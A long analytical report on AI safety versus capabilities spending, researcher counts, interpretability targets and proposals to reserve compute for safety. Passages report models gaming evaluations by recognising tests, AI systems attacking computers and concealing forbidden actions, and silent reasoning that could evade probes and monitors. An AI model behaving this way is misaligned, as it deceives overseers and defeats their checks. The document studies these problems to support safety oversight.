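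*Safety Spending at Scale*, another page on the same wiki, puts safety spending much higher, at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, and capabilities investment at roughly 100 to 150 times that. Its minimum figure for capabilities spending, $100 billion, is 80 to 143 times its safety figures, and the ratio would be higher if capabilities spending is well above that minimum. In a comparison with medicine, the page also puts safety at 1% to 3% of AI research and development, which would make the total only 33 to 100 times the safety budget. Both ratios can be true only if "capabilities investment" covers much more than research and development, but the page does not define the term.

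The components of the $700 million to $1.25 billion are estimates for 2025, and the page shows no calculation for any of them:

- $400 million to $700 million from leading AI companies
- $150 million to $250 million from philanthropy
- $100 million to $200 million from governments
- $50 million to $100 million from universities

The philanthropic figure looks too low, because *AI safety funder bulletin* counts about $550 million in grants for the same year. Using that number raises the total to between $1.1 billion and $1.55 billion and lowers the ratio to between 65 and 91. A third page on the wiki, *Field Building Analysis*, gives $110 million to $130 million for philanthropy in 2024. Even allowing for a year's growth, the sources probably don't cover the same funders.

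The $100 billion figure is no more reliable. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States alone at $285.9 billion in 2025. Dividing that by the wiki's safety total gives a ratio between about 230 and 410. This investment figure is better sourced but still a poor measure of capabilities spending. It includes money for companies that build products on other firms' models, and 1,953 AI companies in the United States received their first funding that year. It also leaves out what Google pays for from its own profits.

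For safety as a whole, the ratio with the best evidence for both figures comes from Anthropic, which measured its own computing for one week. Safety research used 6% and other research 94%, a ratio of about 1 to 16. Other developers probably give safety a smaller share.

### Counting researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed headcount of the field, estimates that 604 people work on technical AI safety at 67 active organisations. The figure is in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The author checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its staff numbers. About 500 more people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

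Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", with a combined 122 staff, about a fifth of the technical total. The largest are Anthropic with 40, Goodfire with 29, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce with 15 and David Bau's university group with 12. Each organisation has only one label, so the figure of 122 may be too high or too low. It includes all 40 people counted at Anthropic, although some may work on other kinds of safety. All 30 people counted at Google DeepMind are labelled "miscellaneous", so the figure omits its mechanistic interpretability team.

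The total is probably too low. One commenter noticed that the author had raised his estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or roughly 180 to 240 interpretability researchers. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the author had also changed his method. The new method assumes that an organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the estimates for early years but isn't evidence that the current count is missing anyone.

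Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished. The field growth analysis lists far fewer, with 85 at the first three companies and none at xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and used a broad definition that included security staff, people preventing harm to users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called its figures too low but refused to supply their own. Anthropic argued that safety work is part of all its key teams, which makes any count by job title incomplete.

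Neither count helps much in estimating the number of capabilities researchers. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, according to Glass.ai, but that includes sales staff, lawyers and accountants, so treating everyone outside safety as a capabilities researcher would exaggerate the gap. *Safety Spending at Scale* links to a summary of the AI job market that puts the number of researchers able to contribute to frontier AI at 5,000 to 10,000 worldwide. That estimate is rough, covers people who could do the work rather than those doing it, and probably includes some safety researchers.

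| People counted | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 373 safety staff at four companies | About 10,600 other employees | 1 to 28 |
| 604 technical safety researchers | 5,000–10,000 frontier researchers | 1 to 8 to 1 to 17 |
| 122 interpretability researchers | 5,000–10,000 frontier researchers | 1 to 41 to 1 to 82 |
| 180–240 interpretability researchers, if the count is too low | 5,000–10,000 frontier researchers | 1 to 21 to 1 to 56 |

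Some estimates of the safety workforce are larger. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives 2,000 to 3,500 dedicated safety researchers, including PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. *Field Building Analysis* repeats the field growth analysis's total of 1,100, which includes policy staff. The higher estimate could be right if many students and academics work on safety outside the organisations in the smaller count. But *Safety Spending at Scale* does not list them, so readers cannot check its estimate organisation by organisation.

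### Papers and fellowship projects

Counting published papers can pick up researchers whom a list of organisations misses. The usual method is to search a large database of AI papers for terms such as "interpretability" or "explainable", then divide the number of matches by the total number of AI papers. But work described as interpretability does not always examine a model's internals, as the résumé example in the NSF study shows.

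A sample read by hand can correct for this. Suppose a search finds 5,000 matches among 100,000 AI papers, half of them really examine a model's internal computations, and the search catches 80% of all such papers. The corrected share is

(5,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100,000 = 3.1%

instead of 5%. There appears to be no corrected figure of this kind for interpretability alone. The closest substitute is the hand-sorted sample of NSF awards, which put interpretability at about 2%. Neither measure captures work that companies keep private, and a paper from two students counts the same as one that used thousands of chips.

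Fellowships give an earlier sign of where the field is heading. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. He assigned research themes to each to see where the field is "betting on training the next line of researchers". A theme's share of these projects and streams reflects which mentors volunteered and what they wanted help with. It is a poor measure of where money goes, because a project for one fellow and a stream for ten may each count once.

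The share also depends on the rule for counting projects with several themes. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for its spring round and labels one of them, a project to detect internal signs of deception and power-seeking and halt an AI agent before it acts, as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If 40 of the 137 projects had the mechanistic interpretability label and two others each, counting every label in full would give mechanistic interpretability a 29% share, while dividing each project equally among its labels would give it just under 10%. Fellowship shares are most useful for comparing years under the same counting rule.

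### Why people and money give different answers

The two ratios differ by the cost of supporting each researcher:

money ratio = people ratio × (cost per understanding researcher ÷ cost per capabilities researcher)

If there is one researcher studying how AI systems work for every 50 working on capabilities, and each capabilities researcher costs four times as much to support, the ratio in money is 1 to 200.

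Computing power is the main reason for the difference in cost per researcher. Three developers' $33.5 billion of research compute, divided among 5,000 to 10,000 frontier researchers, comes to $3.4 million to $6.7 million each, before salaries. Outside the large AI companies, the middle estimates for philanthropy, Goodfire and governments add up to $107 million. Divided among the 82 interpretability researchers counted outside Anthropic, that comes to $1.3 million each, including salaries. This figure is probably too high, because government grants pay many academics whom the headcount leaves out.

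Pay widens the difference further. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that a senior researcher earns $800,000 to $2 million at an AI company, compared with $250,000 to $600,000 at a safety research organisation and $120,000 to $250,000 at a university. The page gives no source for these ranges, but if they are roughly right, one senior company researcher's salary could pay several academics. A foundation that moves $10 million from a company to universities may therefore add many researchers without changing the money ratio.

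The same division helps check the estimate for Anthropic. The middle case works out to about $3 million of computing power a year for each of 60 researchers studying how AI systems work, almost as much as the lower figure for a capabilities researcher. The low case works out to $0.9 million for each of 40 people. Amodei has said that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources, which fits the low case better, although building large feature dictionaries can be expensive. The company figure, and therefore the $460 million total, is more likely to be too high than too low.

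### Whether the gap is widening

The gap in staff numbers is probably widening slowly. Technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year, according to the field growth analysis, and a commenter who compared this with data on capabilities researchers estimated that the number of capabilities researchers has grown by 30% to 40% a year. At those rates, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would rise by 7% to 16% a year, or roughly a quarter to a half over three years. Both growth rates are weak evidence. The 21% comes from a curve fitted to all the years since 2010, and the method overstates the early years, so recent growth may have been faster. Interpretability could also be growing at a different rate from technical safety as a whole.

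The ratio in money depends on whose spending is counted. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If safety kept the same share of research compute, its budget grew just as fast and the ratio inside the company did not change. Anthropic has published only one week of data, so outsiders don't know whether the share rose or fell.

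Independent researchers have probably fallen further behind the companies. *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 and supply 56% of the total, which implies about $1.8 billion from all the funders it covers. That total would be more than three times the 2025 figure. It would have grown more slowly than Anthropic's research spending but much faster than capital expenditure, which the four technology companies planned to raise by 77%. The same forecast can therefore show the gap widening or narrowing, depending on which kind of company spending it is compared with.

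A team of fixed size would fall behind fastest in computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If an interpretability group's computing budget only doubled each year, it would shrink by almost 40% a year relative to those models. Better methods could offset some of this, and a group studying small models may not need to keep up. But a group that wants to examine the newest models will need either a budget that grows with them or access to a developer's machines.

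## Published targets for reliable interpretability, and progress towards them

The gap in spending matters most if researchers need to understand AI systems by a particular date. In April 2025, Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also bet that a dependable diagnostic scan for advanced AI would exist within five to ten years. Since then, interpretability researchers have exposed a serious weakness in the safety tests of one commercial model. However, neither that work nor the other results discussed here include both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved away from trying to explain models completely.

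### The goal and the bet

Amodei states the 2027 goal in one sentence of his essay, writing that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by then. He does not list the problems, set a threshold for success or make clear whether "by 2027" means the start or end of that year.

Amodei's longer forecast sets a higher standard: he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He imagines something like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its rules. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and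 after treatment.

Amodei based his bet on the field's "current trajectory", but he worried that even five years might be too long, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that an extra year or two could determine whether a working scan existed in time.

He also opposed making such scans a legal requirement, because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to specify what companies should have to do. Nobody has defined the test for Anthropic's goal either, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has passed it.

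Amodei mentions interpretability work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and urges both to put more resources into it, but he mentions no dated target at either company. Anthropic publishes dates for other safety goals and announces when those dates change. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted to concentrate resources on a different goal. If the company tracked the interpretability goal in the same way, a delay would be just as visible.

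### What would count as success

The table breaks the goal into parts, with a suggested testable version of each. The 90% and 1% thresholds are illustrations, and Anthropic has not endorsed them.

| Wording | What it leaves open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| "model problems" | Deception, cheating on tasks, sabotage and ordinary errors could all count | A list of problems, published before testing |
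| "most" | Over half of the types of problem, or over half of the individual cases | At least 90% of cases of each type |
| "reliably" | How many false alarms are acceptable | Alarms on fewer than 1% of clean cases |
| "detect" | Whether finding a planted flaw is enough | Finding problems that nobody planted |

False alarms deserve particular attention, because a test that flagged every model would detect every problem. Let p be the share of cases that are bad, d the share of bad cases the test catches, and f the share of good cases it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is correct is

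pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 cases, the test catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

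How much a 5% false-alarm rate matters depends on how often the test is run. Anthropic's internal monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and at that scale a 5% rate would produce about 50 million false alarms in a month. A much higher rate could be acceptable for a scan that a developer runs once before releasing a model, since experts could spend days investigating each alarm.

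Small tests also provide little evidence of reliability. A method that catches only 40% of flaws would find three out of three about 6% of the time, but it would almost never find 18 out of 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean cases with no false alarms. No developer has 300 separate frontier models, so researchers would have to use many variants of a few models. A method that works on one variant will probably work on similar ones, so these results would be weaker evidence than results from separate models.

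Scans are hardest to test on problems that nobody planted, because researchers don't know how many exist. A developer could record the problems its scan found before release and compare them with those that users and staff discovered over the next six months. If 40 problems came to light and the scan had found 22 of them, it would have detected 55%, just enough to count as "most". The real rate would probably be lower, since some problems would escape both the scan and the users.

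### Searching for a planted flaw

In 2025, Anthropic tested its interpretability tools by having a "red team" deliberately give a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded, and that some of them used the tools productively.

This exercise was more realistic than the earlier experiment on code with hidden vulnerabilities, which tested a detector for a fault the researchers already knew about. The blue teams had to identify the problem as well as confirm it. But they knew there was something to find, unlike a developer checking an ordinary model. Giving them some models without a planted flaw would have shown how often they wrongly reported one.

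The successes are also hard to credit to interpretability alone, since only some of the teams used it effectively. A better comparison would randomly assign interpretability tools to half the teams and measure how often and how quickly each half found the flaw. Amodei claims only that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience, and he says the methods still needed to work at a larger scale.

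### A weakness nobody planted

A later case at Anthropic comes closer to what the goal requires. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

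Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some concept, in this case being under evaluation. Researchers commonly find such a direction by comparing the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without. They then subtract it while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the change. When the evaluation signal was weakened, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of the tests.

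The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than 8%. It could be higher because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and lower because changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in other ways. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help to separate the two effects. Even so, the result showed that a perfect score was misleading, a problem the researchers had not created themselves.

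In this case, researchers used interpretability to repair a behavioural test, which then revealed the problem. The method required little of the detailed reverse-engineering that the field had spent years on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda treats this as a reason to reconsider what interpretability researchers should do.

### The sparse autoencoder results

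Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that the autoencoders' learned dictionaries would make any activation readable. The team found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active dictionary entries, and showed that the method still worked on frontier models.

Those improvements were difficult to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team did not know what a smaller error meant in practice. A dictionary that left out only 5% of the information in an activation could still omit the sign of deception a monitor needs.

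The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It predicted that a probe built from a few dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because it would rely on concepts instead of accidental patterns in the training examples. That prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team then gave the method lower priority, according to the title of one of its progress updates, listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

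These results are evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders to detect known problems. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to find unknown problems, and the team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things it did not expect. A scan like the one Amodei describes would need to find both kinds of problem. Researchers could perhaps use an autoencoder to find what to look for, then a simpler probe to check for it in every conversation.

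### Reading models' internal representations in 2026

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. To build the lens, researchers compute Jacobians at N positions in a large collection of text and average them:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

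Applying J to a layer's activations produces a list of words or word fragments. In the earlier Dallas example, a good lens should show "Texas" at a middle layer, even though the model writes only "Austin".

Some positions in the text produce noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, whose main effect is to discard the worst clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and they don't report how often the lens would catch harmful reasoning or raise a false alarm. They have released the code, so other researchers can measure these rates.

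Other methods use a second model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of words, but *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the second model can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report. Tracing a description back to a specific part of the activation is also hard. An investigator might therefore find a detailed, convincing account of a plot that the first model never considered.

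In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the belief that most individual neurons are too muddled to study. A well-known image model has a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to snails' shells, and concluded that it detects pointy objects.

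He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which doesn't account for any mistakes in the meanings he assigned.

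In a preliminary estimate, Goodfire found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neuron poles treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the claim, calls the work solid but rejects the idea that interpretability has jumped from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models, and having one main job is a different standard from having an explanation that passes a test.

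Goodfire has since published more systematic checks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test written descriptions of neurons in several ways, including whether someone can use them to predict when a neuron will fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Such exceptions matter a great deal to someone looking for rare dangerous behaviour, because a description can be right nearly all the time and still omit that behaviour.

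Nanda objects that harmful behaviour could come from neurons acting together. A neuron for pointy objects might be harmless by itself but be part of a dangerous plan when it fires alongside a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so labelling every neuron would still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a broadly hopeful essay about Cammarata's work, also describes mechanistic interpretability as "very far from being solved".

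### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

A team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now aims to work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, and invites other researchers to do the same. It says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but acknowledges that more time and investment might succeed and does not want everyone else to stop trying.

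Under the new approach, the team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests connected to a larger goal. A proxy task is useful only if success would persuade the team that it had moved closer to that goal. One such task is reducing a model's awareness of being tested. The team also favours the simplest method that works, even if it reveals little about the model's mechanisms.

Proxy tasks could help with Anthropic's 2027 goal by letting researchers measure detection one problem at a time. If researchers listed ten problems and passed a demanding test on eight, they could reasonably claim to detect most of the problems on that list. Proxy tasks are less helpful for the broad scan in Amodei's longer forecast, because researchers can't design one for a problem nobody has imagined.

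The change also makes interpretability spending harder to count. The team says that its new work is broader than mechanistic interpretability and attaches little importance to the name. A company could keep the same researchers and budget while some of their work moved from "interpretability" into broader technical safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

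One commenter on the post argued that choosing research by its expected impact could prevent the most important discoveries. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk even if they never solve the whole problem.

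*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that pragmatic researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats cheaper methods based on watching a model's outputs. Research that improves understanding without beating those methods would then lose support. Funders could reduce this danger by reserving some money for research with no immediate use, but they would need another way to tell whether it was making progress.

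### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had also been full reverse-engineering, made a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that models' outputs may be becoming a less reliable guide to their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. White-box monitoring therefore has to improve just to compensate for other methods becoming less reliable.

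The other main reason was a growing need to investigate incidents. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. After an incident like that, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. This is easier than scanning a model in advance, because investigators already know which behaviour to explain.

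On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the areas as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but gives no separate figure for interpretability.

The new priorities could improve Anthropic's chances of meeting the 2027 goal, because detecting most problems does not require a complete explanation of the model. However, results expected within 6 to 18 months would arrive between June 2027 and June 2028, so some would be late even if the deadline is the end of 2027.

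With fewer people working on complete explanations, a general scan is probably less likely to arrive within the forecast 5–10 years, unless Goodfire's work or similar research makes those explanations much easier to produce. Amodei based his bet on the trajectory of early 2025, when Anthropic's team was still mainly pursuing full understanding. Lindsey says the team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, so it has not abandoned the longer-term aim.

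### How reliable detection needs to be

In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Nanda is responding to the argument that developers should look inside AI systems because a deceptive AI could say whatever they wanted to hear but would have more trouble faking its internal calculations. He accepts that outputs can mislead but thinks the tools for looking inside have equally serious faults. They capture only part of what a model represents, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many messy, special-purpose rules beside the tidy mechanisms that researchers find easiest to describe.

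Above all, he doubts that anyone could prove a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would be good evidence that the model can deceive, but researchers who found none might simply have missed it. It is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule deception out. An advanced model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot read.

Nanda concedes that forecasts about future science deserve limited confidence, and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. His standard is much stricter than Amodei's goal. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, whereas a method could detect "most" problems by catching just over half of them. Anthropic could therefore meet its 2027 goal and Nanda could still be right.

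Partial detection can still be useful under either view. Amodei writes that each advance improves the chance of finding problems, and Nanda wants interpretability to serve as one of several defences. A probe that uses little compute could check every case and pass the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive test, such as having another AI read the model's written reasoning.

In the earlier example, the probe flagged 585 of 10,000 cases, and only 90 of them were bad. Suppose a second test checks those 585 cases. It also catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It would flag 81 of the bad cases and about 25 of the good ones, so 77% of the final flags would be correct instead of 15%. The expensive second test would have to run on only 6% of all cases. But the two tests together would miss 19 bad cases, while the probe alone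 would miss ten.

Developers could instead act on an alarm from either test. That would catch 99 of the 100 bad cases, but they would have to run both tests on everything and deal with more than 960 false alarms. They might accept this for a few decisions with catastrophic consequences, and prefer the stricter rule for everyday use.

Both calculations depend on the tests making different mistakes. If the probe and the AI reader both rely on signs that appear when a model puts its intentions into words, a model that reasons silently could evade both. Researchers could check whether the mistakes differ by planting flaws that one test is known to miss and measuring how often the other finds them.

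## Proposals to reserve a share of compute or budgets

Some proposals would reserve a share of an AI company's resources for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its existing computing power. In 2024, a group of scientists called for a third of research budgets, and in 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a legal minimum of about 25% of computing power. None of the three reserves a part specifically for research into how AI systems work. A third of Anthropic's research computing would be more than five times what the company appears to spend on safety now.

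### What a share rule has to specify

Unlike a fixed sum, a reserved share grows with the company. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was almost four times its bill for the same months of 2025, so a safety budget set in dollars would have lost about three quarters of its size relative to that bill in a year.

A proposal to reserve a share for safety research has to define the total from which the share is taken, such as research computing, all computing, or the whole research budget including salaries. If the total is a fixed research budget, a larger safety share has to come out of capabilities research, while a share of all computing can instead come out of the computing used to serve customers.

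Such a proposal also needs a definition of qualifying work and a period over which to measure the share. With an annual average, a company could postpone its safety experiments until a big training run had finished. A weekly minimum would prevent that, but might force safety teams to use chips before they had an experiment ready. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the result.

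### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the same four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

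The words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge fixed the base at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI obtained later did not count. The South China Morning Post left those words out, which made the pledge seem to cover four years of future purchases. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If Anthropic had promised 20% of its computing bill for the first half of 2025, safety would have received $0.47 billion every six months. A year later, the same amount would have been 5% of the bill.

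OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. That month Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that the team had never been allocated the promised computing power. Their account covers one team, but OpenAI had promised the 20% to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. In its pledge, OpenAI did not name anyone to check the total or say how much it would provide each year. The four years do not end until July 2027, so even if OpenAI had provided almost nothing by 2024, it could have said it was not yet late.

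In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators with that access could check whether OpenAI was spending a promised share of its compute or budget on safety, though this commitment doesn't set such a share.

### A third of research budgets

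In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Unlike OpenAI's base, these budgets grow each year. They also cover salaries, so a company could meet the target by hiring researchers or giving them chips. Because the target includes ethical use, a company could also meet it while spending little on interpretability.

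The one-third target would amount to about $2.0 billion of Anthropic's estimated $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The 6% safety share that the company measured in July would amount to about $0.36 billion. The extra $1.6 billion would come out of the computing budget for capabilities work, reducing it by 29%.

### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

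In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The group calls its numbers tentative.

These minimums would slow AI development as well as pay for safety work. On Anthropic's half-year bill of $8.95 billion, spending on capabilities would fall from about $5.6 billion to at most $0.45 billion, a cut of 92%. Spending on serving customers, including free users, would roughly double to at least $6.3 billion.

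A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results of all work done on the reserved chips, and nearly all the code. A company that used the chips for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Outside auditors would check the logs and approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

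The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. The starting minimum is low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Anthropic already devotes 6% of its research computing to safety, or about 4% of its total, so the starting minimum would barely change how much it spends, and publication would be the larger change.

That requirement could be awkward for interpretability. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies might keep their newest algorithms out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant. A team that traces circuits in a commercial model could hardly avoid describing how the model is built. But companies could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. Outside interpretability groups have far less computing power than company teams, so they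 might gain more from this option than from any of the grant programmes described earlier.

The table applies each rule to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. None of the rules sets the share of safety computing that goes to research into how AI systems work, so the last column assumes a quarter, the middle estimate used earlier for Anthropic.

| Rule | Base | Safety computing | Understanding research, at a quarter |
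|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measured 6% | Research computing, $5.93 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.09 billion |
| AI Futures Project, opening 5% | All computing, $8.95 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.11 billion |
| 20% of a base fixed a year earlier | All computing in the first half of 2025, $2.33 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.12 billion |
| 20% of a current base | All computing, $8.95 billion | $1.79 billion | $0.45 billion |
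| One third | Research computing, $5.93 billion | $1.98 billion | $0.49 billion |
| AI Futures Project, later 25% | All computing, $8.95 billion | $2.24 billion | $0.56 billion |

The 20% promise would reserve almost four times as much computing if it applied to the current total rather than the total a year earlier. A third of research computing is slightly less than a quarter of all computing, so the percentages alone are a poor guide to which rule is stricter.

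### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model follows one company over 18 months, from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan calls reaching that endpoint "finishing the frontier." The company starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

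Capability research has diminishing returns. Halving its share slows progress by 29%, and delays the endpoint by about four months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is safety's share of computing power, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(s / 0.05)

The first half represents learning that needs no reserved chips, such as what a company discovers by studying models already in use. Raising safety's share from 5% to 15% increases the rate of learning by 37%.

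The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The risk in any month is

(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of having a model of a given capability around for a month, and k is the risk of each further step in capability. Both usually rise as models improve, while safety knowledge reduces both. If the monthly risks add up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

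Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Within that limit, the company can cut customers' share from 45% to about 35% and raise safety's from 5% to about 15%. This doesn't delay any capabilities, because capability research keeps its 50% share.

Taking computing power from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But people also live with each dangerous model for longer, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up once frontier development is finished.

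The best source of compute for the extra safety research depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If customers can use all of them, finishing the frontier raises customers' share to 95%, so every month of delay is a large loss and the compute should come from customers. If customers can use none of them, their share stays at 45%, the loss from delay is much smaller, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the frontier is finished.

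With customers paying and safety's share held at about 15%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company uses more of its safety computing power early, since knowledge gained early reduces all later risks. The best schedule Gan found starts safety's share at more than a third of all computing power and ends it at 5%. A simpler schedule, with 26% at first and then 5%, lowers the probability to 52%. Gan defines "early" by capability, and the equations imply that the 26% stage lasts about 12 of the 18 months.

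### How much rests on the assumptions

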